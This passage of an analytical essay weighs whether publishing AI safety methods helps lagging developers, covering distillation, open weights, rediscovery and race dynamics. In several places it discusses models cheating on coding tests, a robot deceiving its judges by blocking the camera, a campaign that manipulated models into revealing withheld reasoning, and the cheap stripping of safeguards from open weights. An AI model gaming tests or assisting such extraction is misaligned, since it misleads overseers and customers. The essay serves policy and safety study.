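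In September, a joint advisory by three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu) to the list of accused companies and described distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy. "Core" may be too strong, because Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the companies they accuse and the agencies have a national interest to defend. But Anthropic, OpenAI and the agencies each describe the practice as large and deliberate.

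Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimated how much distillation, or training on another model's answers, helps. MiniMax had at least 10 million exchanges with Claude. If each contained about 10,000 tokens, the company collected 100 billion tokens, far more than the roughly 4 billion DeepSeek needed to distil its R1 model into smaller ones. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on R1's answers scored 72.6% on a hard mathematics test, not far below R1's own 79.8%, though a 1.5-billion-parameter version scored only 28.9%. Epoch AI guessed, with low confidence, that distillation helps a developer as much as having several times more computing power, but did not think this would make up for the tenfold shortage that many lagging developers face.

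When a lagging developer copies a frontier model, the safety benefit depends on which behaviours carry over. Suppose a frontier company has stopped its model from cheating on coding tests. If a lagging developer collects a million of that model's honest solutions and trains its own model on them, that model should learn to write honest solutions too. The developer gets the behaviour without learning the method, because the solutions don't show how the frontier company stopped the cheating.

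That may be enough until the developer starts reinforcement learning of its own. Epoch AI points out that imitation alone can't easily produce a model that reasons well on many kinds of task, so lagging developers will probably still need large-scale reinforcement learning. Their models will then face automatic checks that can be gamed, and may learn to cheat again. If so, a published recipe such as inoculation prompting would still be useful to a developer that distils heavily. This follows from how the two kinds of training work, but no public experiment seems to have tested it.

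Refusals probably survive distillation less well than honest coding. Anthropic says that illicitly distilled models are "unlikely to retain those safeguards". One likely reason is that a developer looking for useful answers has little need to collect refusals. Another is that frontier companies keep some safeguards outside the model, such as filters and account monitoring, and training on the model's answers can't copy those. The weak safeguards of Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro fit this explanation, since Anthropic accused the developers of both models of illicit distillation. However, either company might have given refusals a low priority anyway.

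A distilled model could also lack skills that the frontier company's model refuses to demonstrate. On a set of 41 browser flaws, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, while the most capable models achieved it on an average of 20. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggested that distillation might explain the difference. A model that refuses to write such attacks gives a distiller no examples to learn from, but Moonshot's lack of computing power could also explain the result.

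Distillers have tried to get more than final answers. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an operation, first seen in July 2026, that manipulated OpenAI's models into outputting reasoning that the company withholds from users. Reasoning is much better training material than the answer alone because it shows how a model reaches the answer, but it doesn't show how OpenAI trained the model to reason that way.

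Distillation may be getting harder. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that new defences have cut the data distillers harvest from Claude by around 90 to 99%. A 90% cut would still have left MiniMax with about 10 billion tokens, more than twice what DeepSeek used for R1's smaller versions, but a 99% cut would have left it with only 1 billion. The better these defences work, the more lagging developers depend on published research.

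### Employees and open weights

An employee who changes jobs can bring the training method to their new employer. They may also know which approaches failed, something papers rarely report. Once the new employer has trained a model with the method, it has the behaviour as well.

Hiring researchers from leading companies doesn't help all lagging developers equally. Researchers move from companies with more computing power to companies with less, for example from OpenAI to Mistral, but Epoch AI notes that they also move in the other direction. Junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, and most Chinese researchers who go to American institutions stay there. DeepSeek may therefore depend more on papers than Mistral does, at least for ideas from American companies.

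A developer that builds on another company's open-weight model immediately gets whatever safety behaviour is in the weights. It can also distil from the model as much as its hardware allows, without fraudulent accounts. But companies seldom release the recipe with the weights. Mozilla looked at sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe required by the standard definition of open-source AI. Anyone who builds on Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, inherits its slightly reduced hacking skill without learning exactly which documents Moonshot removed.

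Some developers do disclose how they train their models. A public consortium in Switzerland released its training data and code along with its model's weights, so other developers can study the whole process. Companies such as Meta and DeepSeek have also described parts of their training recipes in technical reports. A lagging developer may get a safety method from one of these reports without reading the academic paper behind it, in which case the paper helped only because another company had read it first.

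### Copying what someone else has shown to be possible

Developers often rediscover a method once they know it exists. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which many runners achieved after one had shown it was possible. A company that sees a rival succeed knows that looking for the method is worthwhile, even if the rival publishes nothing. Rediscovery gives a developer both the behaviour and a way to produce it, though that way may differ from the original method.

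A small team of academics built its own version of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, before DeepMind published the full method. For seven months after AlphaFold 2's release, outsiders knew only the broad outline of its design, not the exact architecture or the details of its training. The academics worked from that outline, and their program, RoseTTAFold, scored 80.3% on one measure of accuracy, against AlphaFold 2's 90.2%. Their paper came out on the same day as DeepMind's, so DeepMind's paper could help them only with the remaining ten points or so. Epoch AI estimates that AlphaFold 2 was also trained with about twice as much computing power, so it's unclear how much of the difference came from the missing details.

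Reasoning models spread in a similar way. After OpenAI released the first one, o1, several other companies had their own within months. Epoch AI had heard by word of mouth that Anthropic needed only about two weeks from o1's announcement. Raschka puts DeepSeek's R1, the best-known of the followers, 130 days behind the frontier at its release. R1 isn't clear evidence of rediscovery, however, because the American agencies say that DeepSeek targeted the reasoning of American models to train it. DeepSeek may have learned from o1 that the method was worth finding and gotten some of its training examples through distillation.

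Replication used to be much slower. Ben Cottier's *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (2022) presents case studies of GPT-3 and similar models. OpenAI published a detailed paper on GPT-3 in May 2020 but kept the weights private. Meta released a model of the same size, OPT-175B, in May 2022. An openly shared equivalent therefore took two years to appear, even with the paper available and the resources of one of the world's richest companies.

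Cottier concluded that the main obstacle to copying GPT-3 was getting enough computing power, followed by finding people who could run training at that scale. Publicity about GPT-3's abilities sped up the copying because it persuaded others that it was worth the expense. Open-source training code and donated computing power also helped. EleutherAI, the nonprofit that later worked on *Deep Ignorance*, had read the published GPT-3 paper and wrote its own training code, but its largest model in early 2022 was about a ninth of GPT-3's size.

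These cases suggest that a paper contributes at least two things: the news that a method works, and details that save readers some trial and error. A product launch can deliver the news just as well. For a commercially useful safety method, the news often gets out anyway, since customers notice when one company's coding model stops cheating. An outside paper then adds only the details. But if a frontier company uses a method that has no visible effect on its product, rivals may not know there is anything to look for, and the paper supplies both the news and the details.

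### Being able to use a published idea

The economists Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal introduced the term absorptive capacity in 1990 for a firm's ability to recognise useful outside knowledge and apply it. They argued that firms acquire this ability largely by doing their own research. For an AI developer, it depends partly on having staff who can tell which of many papers matter, a training system the developer can modify, and spare computing power to test an idea before risking a full training run on it.

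The experience of MiniMax and Zhipu suggests that followers still have to do a lot of research. Both can learn from published papers, open models and, allegedly, distillation, yet they use much more computing power on experiments than on their final training runs. If copying were easy, they could skip most of those experiments. Even a company that understood a new method immediately might need about three months for a new training run, according to an illustrative estimate by Epoch AI, and leading developers would keep advancing in the meantime.

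Computing power limits some safety methods much more than others. Two years is too pessimistic for most of them because they are part of post-training, which usually costs far less than the main training run. Inoculation prompting costs almost nothing to try, while filtering the main training data requires retraining the model from scratch. RLHF falls in between, mainly because it needs human judgement. A nonprofit that wants to know whether small developers will be able to use its published method could start by comparing it with these three.

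Frontier companies have the most absorptive capacity, so they can use a new paper sooner, which also weakens the claim that publication mainly helps those behind. If the story about o1 is right, Anthropic needed two weeks for something that took other companies months. Epoch AI argues that spillovers run in both directions for the same reason. Frontier companies still follow the academic literature, and they can copy an open-weight rival's innovations at least as easily as the rival can copy theirs.

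A frontier company that lacks the method may well gain more from a paper than a lagging developer does. If the frontier company already has the method, the biggest gains probably go to well-funded lagging developers such as Moonshot and Alibaba, which can use the paper but may not yet have an equally good method. A start-up with a dozen staff may gain very little from the paper itself and is more likely to benefit later, when it builds on an open-weight model whose developer used the method.

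### When AI agents do the searching

AI agents can now do some of the work of rediscovery. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, 2026) describes agents working as alignment researchers at Anthropic. The agents reduced ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

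A paper on a safety method saves its readers the work of finding the method themselves. If a developer's agents could find an equally good one in a week, the paper saves the developer about a week. Agents are most likely to find the commercially useful methods, because they need a failure they can measure in order to try many fixes and keep the best, and the failures customers complain about are mostly easy to measure. Academics who spend a year on a better fix for sycophancy may learn that several companies' agents found one first.

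The agents still need somebody to notice a failure and devise a good measure of it before they can start. Once a measure exists, every developer's agents can use it, so a paper that describes a new failure and how to measure it may speed up other developers more than a paper with one fix. The agents also worked on small models, so some of their methods may not carry over to a model with trillions of parameters, which is also a problem for most academic work.

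It is less clear who gains from automated research. Frontier companies can run more copies of better agents, which Epoch AI thought could widen the capability gap even if the gap in computing power stayed the same. Automated research also makes it more likely that a frontier company already has a method by the time an outsider publishes it. Publication would then speed up frontier companies less, which would strengthen the claim that it mainly helps lagging developers. But lagging developers can also use automated research, either by paying for the frontier companies' agents, where the terms of service allow it, or by running an open-weight model that is a few months behind.

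Agents can also speed up adoption by reading a paper, writing the code and running the first tests. This lets a developer with few specialists use research it would once have had to ignore. Publication becomes more valuable if agents speed up adoption more than discovery, and less valuable if the reverse is true. Chen and colleagues' result is evidence of faster discovery, but adoption has quite possibly sped up just as much, since following a published method is usually easier than inventing one.

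### A worked example

Invented numbers make the effect of each route easier to see. Suppose a nonprofit publishes a safety method in month 4, and each month of having it early is worth 1.5 months of progress to any developer. A lagging developer needs two months to adopt the published version, so it has the method working in month 6. It would have found the method on its own in month 10, so publication gives it the method four months early, which is worth $1.5 \times 4 = 6$ months of progress.

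If the developer could have got the same behaviour through distillation by month 7, publication saves it only one month, and the gain falls to 1.5 months. A frontier company that would not have found the method until month 12, and needs one month to adopt it, has the method in month 5. That is seven months early, and the company gains 10.5 months.

| Developer | Has the method with publication | Would have had it without | Months early | Gain in months of progress |
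|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lagging, no distillation | Month 6 | Month 10 | 4 | 6 |
| Lagging, with distillation | Month 6 | Month 7 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Frontier, lacks the method | Month 5 | Month 12 | 7 | 10.5 |
| Frontier, already has it | Already has it | Already has it | 0 | 0 |

The value of 1.5 is far too high for a real method. By most estimates, a gain of six months would close the whole gap between open-weight and closed models, and no single safety method is likely to do that. A value of 0.1 would reduce the gains to 0.4, 0.1 and 0.7 months. If the method is worth the same to every developer, the order of the gains stays the same, because it depends only on how early each developer gets the method.

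The distillation case assumes that copying the behaviour is as good as having the recipe, which is doubtful for a developer that runs its own reinforcement learning. If distillation supplies only a share $s$ of the benefit, the developer gains the full value between months 6 and 7 and the missing share between months 7 and 10:

$$\text{gain} = 1.5 \times \bigl(1 + 3(1 - s)\bigr)$$

With $s = 1$ the gain is again 1.5, and with $s = 0$ it is 6, the same as without distillation. If distillation supplies half the benefit, the gain is 3.75. How much publication adds therefore depends heavily on how well safety behaviour survives distillation, and there is little evidence on that so far.

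Absorptive capacity changes the result just as much. A lagging developer that needs six months to adopt the published method would have it in month 10, the same month it would have found it alone, and so gains nothing. Agents affect both dates. If they let the developer find the method by month 6 and cut adoption time to half a month, publication puts it a month and a half ahead. The gain is then 2.25 months.

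In this example, a frontier company that lacks the method gains more from publication than any single lagging developer does. Lagging developers could still gain more in total. Two of them without distillation would together gain 12 months, compared with the frontier company's 10.5, but if they had full access to distillation, it would take eight of them to exceed the frontier company's gain. If every frontier company already has the method, only lagging developers benefit from publication, even if each gains just a few weeks.

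## Is it good or bad for safety when a lagging developer gains the method?

When a lagging developer adopts a published safety method, its models should become safer. The method's spread is bad for safety only if its harms outweigh that benefit. A published fix for reward hacking, for example, spares the developer's customers a lot of broken software and saves the developer months of searching for its own fix. A developer with no safety researchers might never have fixed the problem.

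Guest and colleagues distinguish two kinds of large-scale risk that alignment work can reduce: accidents, in which an AI system does something nobody intended, and misuse, in which somebody gets a system to do what its developer didn't want, such as help build a biological weapon. Companies may invest too little in preventing either, because they can capture much of the value of their products without bearing an equal share of the damage from a catastrophe, and because a gain in usefulness is easier to measure than a fall in risk. These incentives apply to lagging developers too, so a free method may give them safety they wouldn't have paid for.

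A more useful model also attracts more users, which gives it more chances to do harm. A rough calculation, which comes from no published source, shows how the two effects combine. Suppose a method cuts the average harm per use by a share $s$ and increases use by a share $g$. The total harm from the developer's models is then multiplied by

$$(1 - s)(1 + g)$$

If the method makes each use 30% less harmful and use grows by 20%, total harm is $0.7 \times 1.2 = 0.84$ times what it was, a fall of 16%. If use grows by 50%, total harm rises by 5%. The extra use also has benefits, so the method can still be good overall if total harm rises slightly. Whether new users are better protected than before depends on what they switched from, since they lose protection if they leave a safer frontier model and gain it if they leave a more careless developer.

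### Four ways a safety method can backfire

Guest and colleagues describe four problems that could cause alignment work to increase large-scale risks. They were writing about alignment work in general, so applying these problems to lagging developers extends their argument. They expected alignment work to be very beneficial overall if people took precautions.

The relative progress problem arises when work advances capabilities more than safeguards. Suppose a lagging developer fixes reward hacking with a published method, sells more subscriptions and spends the money on a larger training run. Its next model is better at coding and therefore better at breaking into computer systems, but the fix does nothing to stop people from using the model for break-ins. A safety improvement can also make a developer comfortable enough to use a system in riskier settings.

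A lagging developer usually reaches abilities that frontier models already have, so the main downside is that more people get those abilities sooner, perhaps with weaker controls.

A method can create a false sense of security by making a system look safer than it is. Guest and colleagues give the example of a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, which looked like grasping to the people judging it. A lagging developer could make a similar mistake if it copied a published method, ran the paper's tests and took good scores as proof that the problem was gone. It might also advertise its use of a well-known method to look responsible, which Guest and colleagues call safety-washing.

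They add that a fix that works on current models can still mislead people about future ones. They suggest it may have been good that Microsoft didn't use RLHF to tame Sydney, since the chatbot's behaviour alerted many people to alignment problems without doing much harm. On this argument, a published method that improves the behaviour of every lagging developer's models could remove some useful warnings. But the next warning may do more harm than Sydney did, and researchers can also demonstrate failures on purpose, without leaving faults in products that people rely on.

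Bostrom raised a related worry about openness in general, that if many developers build on the same design, their systems may all contain the same flaw. A popular safety method could have this effect even if it improves every model that uses it. If ten developers use the same published fix for reward hacking, they might all miss the same kind of cheating, which probably wouldn't happen if each used a different fix.

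### Safe enough to sell

The third problem Guest and colleagues describe is the "dangerous valley", where a system is safe enough for its developer to profit from releasing it but not safe enough for society to benefit. Suppose, for example, that a release would earn the developer $100 million and be worth another $100 million to its customers. A catastrophe would cost $10 billion in total, but the developer would go bankrupt after losing $1 billion.

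- The developer expects to gain from a release if the chance of catastrophe is below 10%, because 10% of $1 billion is $100 million.
- Society expects to gain only if the chance is below 2%, because 2% of $10 billion is $200 million.

The valley is the range between 2% and 10%. At 15%, a self-interested developer keeps the model to itself. A safety method that cuts the chance to 5% makes the release profitable, but society's expected loss is then $500 million, for a benefit of $200 million. A better method that cut the chance to 1% would make the release good for everyone.

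The valley is a problem only if the danger was stopping the developer from releasing the model. A developer that ignores the risk will release the model at 15% anyway, and then the weaker method prevents an expected loss of $1 billion. Some lagging developers seem closer to this case, since Moonshot and DeepSeek both released models with weak safeguards. But a developer may hold back a model because it is too unreliable to sell, and a commercially useful safety method can fix the unreliability while leaving other dangers in place. Moonshot may have reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking skills partly so that it could release the weights. If it would otherwise have kept the weights private, the filter could have made the world less safe.

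Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, found a similar effect in a mathematical model of states competing over a risky technology. When the states are not yet deploying the riskiest technologies, making those technologies safer encourages more risk-taking. This extra risk-taking, which economists call risk compensation, can cancel part of the safety gain or outweigh it.

Guest and colleagues suggest licences that would let a regulator block releases too dangerous for society. In the example above, a regulator that enforced the 2% limit would stop the developer from releasing the model at 5%, so publishing the method could not cause this kind of harm. The danger of helping a lagging developer therefore depends partly on the law where it operates.

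### When the wrong people benefit

The bad principal problem is that a better-aligned system is more useful to whoever controls it, including people who want to do harm. Guest and colleagues use "principal" for the person or organisation whose intentions the system follows, and give the example of a totalitarian government that uses AI for mass surveillance. A university that publishes a method to stop models from making things up can't prevent such a government from reading it. The method would help the government search millions of private messages, and would also reduce the risk of an accident that might have made the government hesitate.

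With most commercial AI systems, the developer is the principal and the person likely to misuse the system is a customer. Better alignment then helps prevent misuse, because the system follows the developer's rules even when a customer wants to break them. Open weights change this, since anyone who can retrain a model can become its principal.

Guest and colleagues expected malicious people to get powerful AI mainly by altering somebody else's model. In 2023, training one of the most powerful models cost tens of millions of dollars, but once a language model's weights were available, removing most of its safety features took only hundreds of dollars and consumer hardware. So even if the developer of an open-weight model uses a published method well, other people's copies may lose much of the safety while keeping the usefulness.

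How much of the safety disappears probably depends on whether users want it. A company that downloads a coding model has no reason to make it cheat on tests again, so that improvement should last unless later training damages it by accident. Refusals should be less likely to last, because the people they are meant to stop have a reason to remove them. If this is right, methods that prevent accidents should survive in open-weight models better than methods that prevent misuse. But a more reliable model is also a better tool for a criminal who has removed its refusals. The early version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained to be helpful but not yet harmless, gives some idea of what such a model is like.

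The earlier calculation can take this into account. Let $r$ be the share of the original harm that comes from people who will remove the safeguards. The method doesn't reduce the harm these people do, so total harm is multiplied by

$$(1 + g)\bigl(1 - s(1 - r)\bigr)$$

With $s = 0.3$ and $g = 0.2$ as before, total harm falls only if $r$ is below about 44%. For accidents in ordinary use, $r$ may be close to zero, but for misuse it could easily be above 44%, even if only one user in a thousand removes the safeguards, because those users may cause most of the harm. The formula also assumes that harmful use grows as fast as ordinary use, but it could grow faster or slower.

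Some methods produce safety that lasts longer. The biology filter that O'Brien and colleagues tested is much harder to undo than refusals. It also adds little to a model's usefulness, so an attacker who undid it would keep little benefit from the method.

### What a smaller lead costs the leader

Spreading the method can also do harm beyond what the lagging developer's own models do, because it shortens the lead that Bostrom thought a careful developer might need. He imagined a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. A developer far ahead could use the slower AI until it found a better method or reached an agreement with the others, but one with close rivals would lose its lead. If there were many close rivals, Bostrom expected at least one to go ahead without adequate safeguards.

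Suppose the leader is six months ahead and a published method reduces this to five and a half. The leader can still spend five months testing a new control system without losing its lead, but not five months and three weeks. Estimates of the gap between open-weight and closed models range from three to ten months, and no single method is likely to change that by more than a few weeks. Any one paper therefore shortens the lead only slightly, though a general policy of publishing such methods could shorten it much more.

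This argument also depends on who the leader's closest rival is. If another frontier company is three weeks behind, the leader already can't stop for six months, and a lagging developer's progress makes little difference. The lagging developer matters more if the frontier companies agree to slow down together, because the length of their pause would then depend on how soon developers outside the agreement could overtake them. People who hope for such an agreement have the strongest reason to worry about the method spreading.

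Closer rivals may also push leading developers to move faster. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that each divide their resources between speed, which improves their chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance of catastrophe. In the model, when the same total resources are spread over more companies, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous. Above a certain number of companies, they keep racing even though each expects that achieving AGI would leave it worse off. Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hurt a company whether or not it took part in the race, so it may as well try to win (UChicago Harris, 2026).

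Publishing a safety method might turn a distant follower into a serious contender, which could have an effect similar to adding a new company. Other results from the model are more encouraging. If one company can convincingly commit to caution, its competitors slow down too. Giving every company more resources always speeds up AGI, but when there are few companies it can also make AGI safer. A free safety method is a bit like extra resources, because it saves staff time and computing power. That comparison isn't part of the model, but it suggests that publication would do more good in an industry with three serious contenders than in one with fifteen.

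Bostrom also saw advantages in closer competition, which makes one small group less likely to keep the benefits of advanced AI for itself. Developers who expect to share in those benefits even if they lose the race have less reason to put speed before safety. He still thought closer competition would probably increase existential risk on balance.

### Does falling behind make people reckless?

Bostrom's argument is mainly about the leader, but a developer that is behind may cut corners to catch up. If so, helping it catch up could make it more careful. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) looked for this behaviour in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited people online and paired them up for a game in which each ran a company in a technology race.

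In each round, both players chose between Safe and Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward one step, while Unsafe moved them one and a half steps and paid more that round. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player with the most steps won 100 units of play money, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize.

A player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the group's maximum (10%, 60% or 90%) multiplied by the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe. A player in the 60% group who chose Unsafe half the time therefore had a 30% chance of a setback.

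These rules make a little risk very attractive. In a race of average length, nine rounds, two players who always choose Safe tie and earn 59 units each. If one switches to Unsafe for a single round, that player wins outright and can expect about 99 units, even when the maximum risk is 90%. A player in the 90% group who always chooses Unsafe can expect only about 12 units against a Safe opponent.

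The main analysis covered 2,888 decisions by 338 people in 172 pairs.

| Maximum risk of a setback | Participants | Average share of Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64.0% |
| 60% | 105 | 55.8% |
| 90% | 136 | 56.4% |

Before collecting the data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, and that their general attitude to risk would predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction. The results about falling behind come from later, exploratory analyses, which are more likely to find patterns that are due to chance.

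The clearest of these results is that people copied their opponents. In one analysis, the odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just chosen it. The evidence on falling behind is much weaker, although players who were behind did choose Unsafe more often than players who were ahead. In the most detailed analysis, after a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each further step behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. If race position had no effect, a result at least this strong would occur about 5% of the time ($p = 0.048$). Leaving out players' first choices gave a similar but weaker result ($p = 0.113$). In simpler versions of the analysis, players who were ahead seemed slightly more likely to choose Unsafe, though this could easily be chance too.

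The effect may also depend on what a player has just done. In the detailed analysis, the estimate reversed once a player had chosen Unsafe, and being further ahead went with slightly more Unsafe choices. The paper's title is therefore too strong for its evidence. Falling behind may make people take more risks in this game, but their opponent's behavior seems to matter much more.

Unlike publication, the game gave the trailing player no free progress, so the experiment can't show whether catching up that way would have led them to take fewer risks. A trailing player could catch up only by choosing Unsafe more often than the opponent, which tended to provoke the opponent into choosing Unsafe too. Only players who won or tied could suffer a setback, so a losing player had less to fear from taking risks. But an AI developer that is behind can still cause a serious accident, which may harm other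 people.

In Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's model of competing states, the risk to everyone can rise or fall when the trailing state catches up. If the competitors are very hostile and the trailing state is fairly close to the leader, it cuts corners to gamble for an advantage, and catching up lowers the risk. If they are only moderately hostile, or the trailing state isn't very capable, it doesn't use the risky technology until it catches up, so closing the gap would presumably add a new danger. Commercial rivals in one country may fit the less hostile case, while American and Chinese developers could fit either, depending on relations between their governments.

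### Technology in return for restraint

A leader might also share some discoveries with a follower if the follower agrees not to pursue another kind of technology, a bargain Stafford and Trager analysed in *The IAEA Solution*. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear technology peacefully and checks that they don't divert it to weapons.

If the leader shares technology with the follower, the follower can still go back to racing if the leader breaks its promise. This threat helps keep the leader honest, and the bargain can work even if neither side can monitor the other perfectly. If the leader instead paid the follower to stay out of the race, the follower could fall too far behind to threaten the leader, who could then stop paying.

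When winning would bring very large rewards, Stafford and Trager found that the two sides can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small. The likely reason, inferred from the rest of their argument, is that each side needs something to lose. If the gap is very large, the follower poses little threat, so the leader has no reason to share anything. If the gap is very small, the follower will want a great deal in return for giving up its good chance of winning, and sharing technology could put it ahead.

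A university or nonprofit that publishes a safety method gives it away without asking for restraint in return. If the leader had planned to offer its private version of the method in exchange for restraint, it now has less to offer. Publication also narrows the gap between developers a little, which could make a bargain easier if the gap was too large and harder if it was already too small. These effects are also inferences, because Stafford and Trager's model has no third party that publishes.

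For now this drawback is mostly hypothetical. Frontier companies don't appear to be offering lagging developers such deals, and if they published one method, they would still have plenty of other technology to trade. The drawback would matter more if governments began to negotiate limits on AI, because access to useful safety methods is one of the less dangerous things a leading country could offer.

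### When only careful developers use a method

A forum post, *Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy*, makes an argument that favours getting safety methods to as many developers as possible. P(doom) is an informal name for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe such as human extinction. The argument has four steps:

1. Researchers show that developers need further safeguards, which take time and computing power.
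2. Without regulation, cautious companies adopt the safeguards and reckless ones don't.
3. The reckless companies move ahead. They attract more investment and use their better models to improve even faster.
4. The company in the lead is therefore more reckless than it would have been if the research had never happened.

The post's remedy is to spend more on advocacy and policy, so that the law requires every developer to adopt the safeguards. But its argument is also a reason to prefer methods that every developer will want to use. If cautious and reckless companies both adopt a safeguard and it slows them equally, no company gets ahead by being careless.

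The post says its weakest assumption may be that caution slows a company down. Unsafe companies might suffer failures that set them back, and business customers might pay more for a safer supplier. Research could also make safety testing cheaper. Even the worst companies might adopt a few methods, which would make them safer than a typical company would have been without the research.

Even a reckless developer will adopt a commercially useful safety method to make money. DeepSeek and Hugging Face adopted published training methods mainly to make their models more helpful. Probably only careful developers will adopt a safeguard that just makes a model slower and more expensive, however widely its inventors publish it. So the methods that spread most easily to lagging developers are also the least likely to put careful companies at a disadvantage.

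However, the same argument can support secrecy. Suppose a cautious frontier company has a private method that makes its models safer and better, which helps it stay ahead of reckless rivals. Publishing the method would make the rivals' models safer but also more competitive. If the cautious company would use its lead to slow down and deal with a serious problem, losing that lead could do more harm than the rivals' safer models do good. If it would race ahead anyway, losing the lead would matter much less.

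Whether helping a lagging developer is good for safety depends mostly on how much safety the method adds compared with usefulness, how well that safety lasts once other people have the model, and how close the race is. A filter for dangerous biology adds lasting safety but almost no usefulness, so it hardly affects the race. Inoculation prompting makes a coding model more useful, but users have good reason to keep the honesty it also brings. DPO is the most doubtful of these methods, since a developer can use it for helpfulness alone and other people may be able to undo any refusals it teaches. If a leader badly needs a few more months to make its own systems safe, helping its rivals with a method like DPO could do more harm than good.

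## What can researchers do other than publish in full?

Suppose an academic or nonprofit researcher has found a fix that stops coding models from cheating on their tests. The researcher could release everything, including the code and training data, or tell nobody. They could also publish a paper without the details needed to use the fix, wait before publishing, share the fix privately, or publish only the test that reveals the cheating. The choice affects who gets the fix, how soon they get it, and who can check that it works.

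### Does publication help protection more than harm?

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) proposed judging any research that people could misuse by whether publishing it helps attackers more than defenders. How much it helps each side depends on whether that side would have got the knowledge anyway and whether it can use it. For defenders, it also depends on whether a good defence exists and how hard it is to get people to adopt it.

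Publishing a software flaw usually helps defenders, because a company can often write a patch within weeks and send it to every user over the internet. But defenders could do little when a researcher showed in 2003 how to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys, because the only complete remedy was to replace the lock system. Shevlane and Dafoe thought AI misuse was often similarly hard to defend against. For example, criminals have used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice on the phone, and a software patch can't stop people from trusting a familiar voice. They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases.

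The test includes considering who would have the knowledge anyway, and this part works well for commercially useful safety methods. Shevlane and Dafoe expected publication to matter most to those in a "Goldilocks zone", who are capable enough to apply a finding but not to discover it. Well-funded lagging developers are often in this zone. A frontier company that already has the method is above it, and a start-up that can't train its own models is below it.

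The test's distinction between attackers and defenders doesn't work as well here, because a lagging developer can be both. If it adopts the fix for test-gaming, its customers get more reliable software, but it also becomes a stronger competitor in a dangerous race. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest in an appendix that their test could also cover careless developers who cause harm by accident. Helping such developers is a drawback of publishing most research, but it's partly the purpose of publishing a safety method.

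They also warn researchers against the excuse that somebody else will soon publish the same thing. They would rather researchers ask what they would want everyone in the field to do. That question makes it harder to justify publishing a risky paper, but also harder to justify withholding a useful one, since many models would be left unsafe if everybody withheld their fixes.

### Five ways to release a fix for test-gaming

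To compare the options, suppose a nonprofit has the fix today and one frontier company already uses it privately. That company gains nothing from any of the options. Suppose also that a rival frontier company would find the fix on its own in six months, and a lagging developer in ten.

With the code and data, the rival needs one month to adopt the fix and the lagging developer needs two. With only a general description, the rival needs two months and the lagging developer needs six. With the test but no fix, each finds its own fix in half the time it would otherwise take.

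| Option | Months early: frontier rival | Months early: lagging developer | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release now | 5 | 8 | Everything |
| Paper without the recipe | 4 | 4 | The idea, if they can rebuild it |
| Full release after six months | 0 | 2 | Everything, but later |
| Private sharing with frontier companies | 5 | 0 | Nothing |
| Test without the fix | 3 | 5 | The failure, but not the fix |

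Full release helps the lagging developer most and makes the work easiest for others to check, but it can't be undone. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that different parts of a release help different groups. The idea matters most to skilled teams that had nearly found it themselves, code to less skilled teams, and trained models to teams that can't afford the training.

**A paper without the recipe** therefore hurts the less skilled developer more. In the example, leaving out the code and data delays the frontier rival by one month and the lagging developer by four. Other researchers who can't reproduce the result also won't know whether the method is flawed or they have missed a detail. The restriction lasts until someone works out the recipe and publishes it, which took about 17 months for character training. Withholding the recipe would hardly work for inoculation prompting, since anyone who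 knows the idea can write the extra sentence themselves.

**A delay** in publishing a security flaw gives the software's maker time to write a patch. OpenAI borrowed the practice in February 2019, when it held back the larger versions of its GPT-2 language model for fear that people would use them to mass-produce fake text. It then released the model in stages. Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version, partly to show that holding a model back was futile. One of them, Aaron Gokaslan, told Shevlane and Dafoe that delays in computer security often last only about a month, while OpenAI's lasted several.

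A delay for the test-gaming fix would need a similar purpose, such as giving a government institute time to check whether models trained with the fix still cheat in ways that are harder to detect. If nobody uses the six months, the delay only leaves the lagging developer's customers with unreliable software for longer.

**Private sharing** can be temporary too. A team at the University of Washington published the code for Grover, a model built to write fake news so that researchers could study how to detect it. For several months the team gave the larger trained versions only to researchers who asked by email, then released them to everyone.

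A frontier company that receives the fix can put it into a product, but its staff may take the idea with them when they change jobs. A government institute can check the fix without gaining a commercial advantage. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, has experience with this kind of work because it helped to develop the *Deep Ignorance* filter.

**Publishing the test without the fix** lets customers and regulators see which models cheat. Developers then have to find their own fixes, which are less likely to all share the same flaw. However, a developer can train its model to pass the published test without stopping it from cheating elsewhere, so the nonprofit should keep some test problems private. Withholding the fix may also delay developers only briefly, since AI agents can use the test to search for one.

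### Arguments for holding methods back

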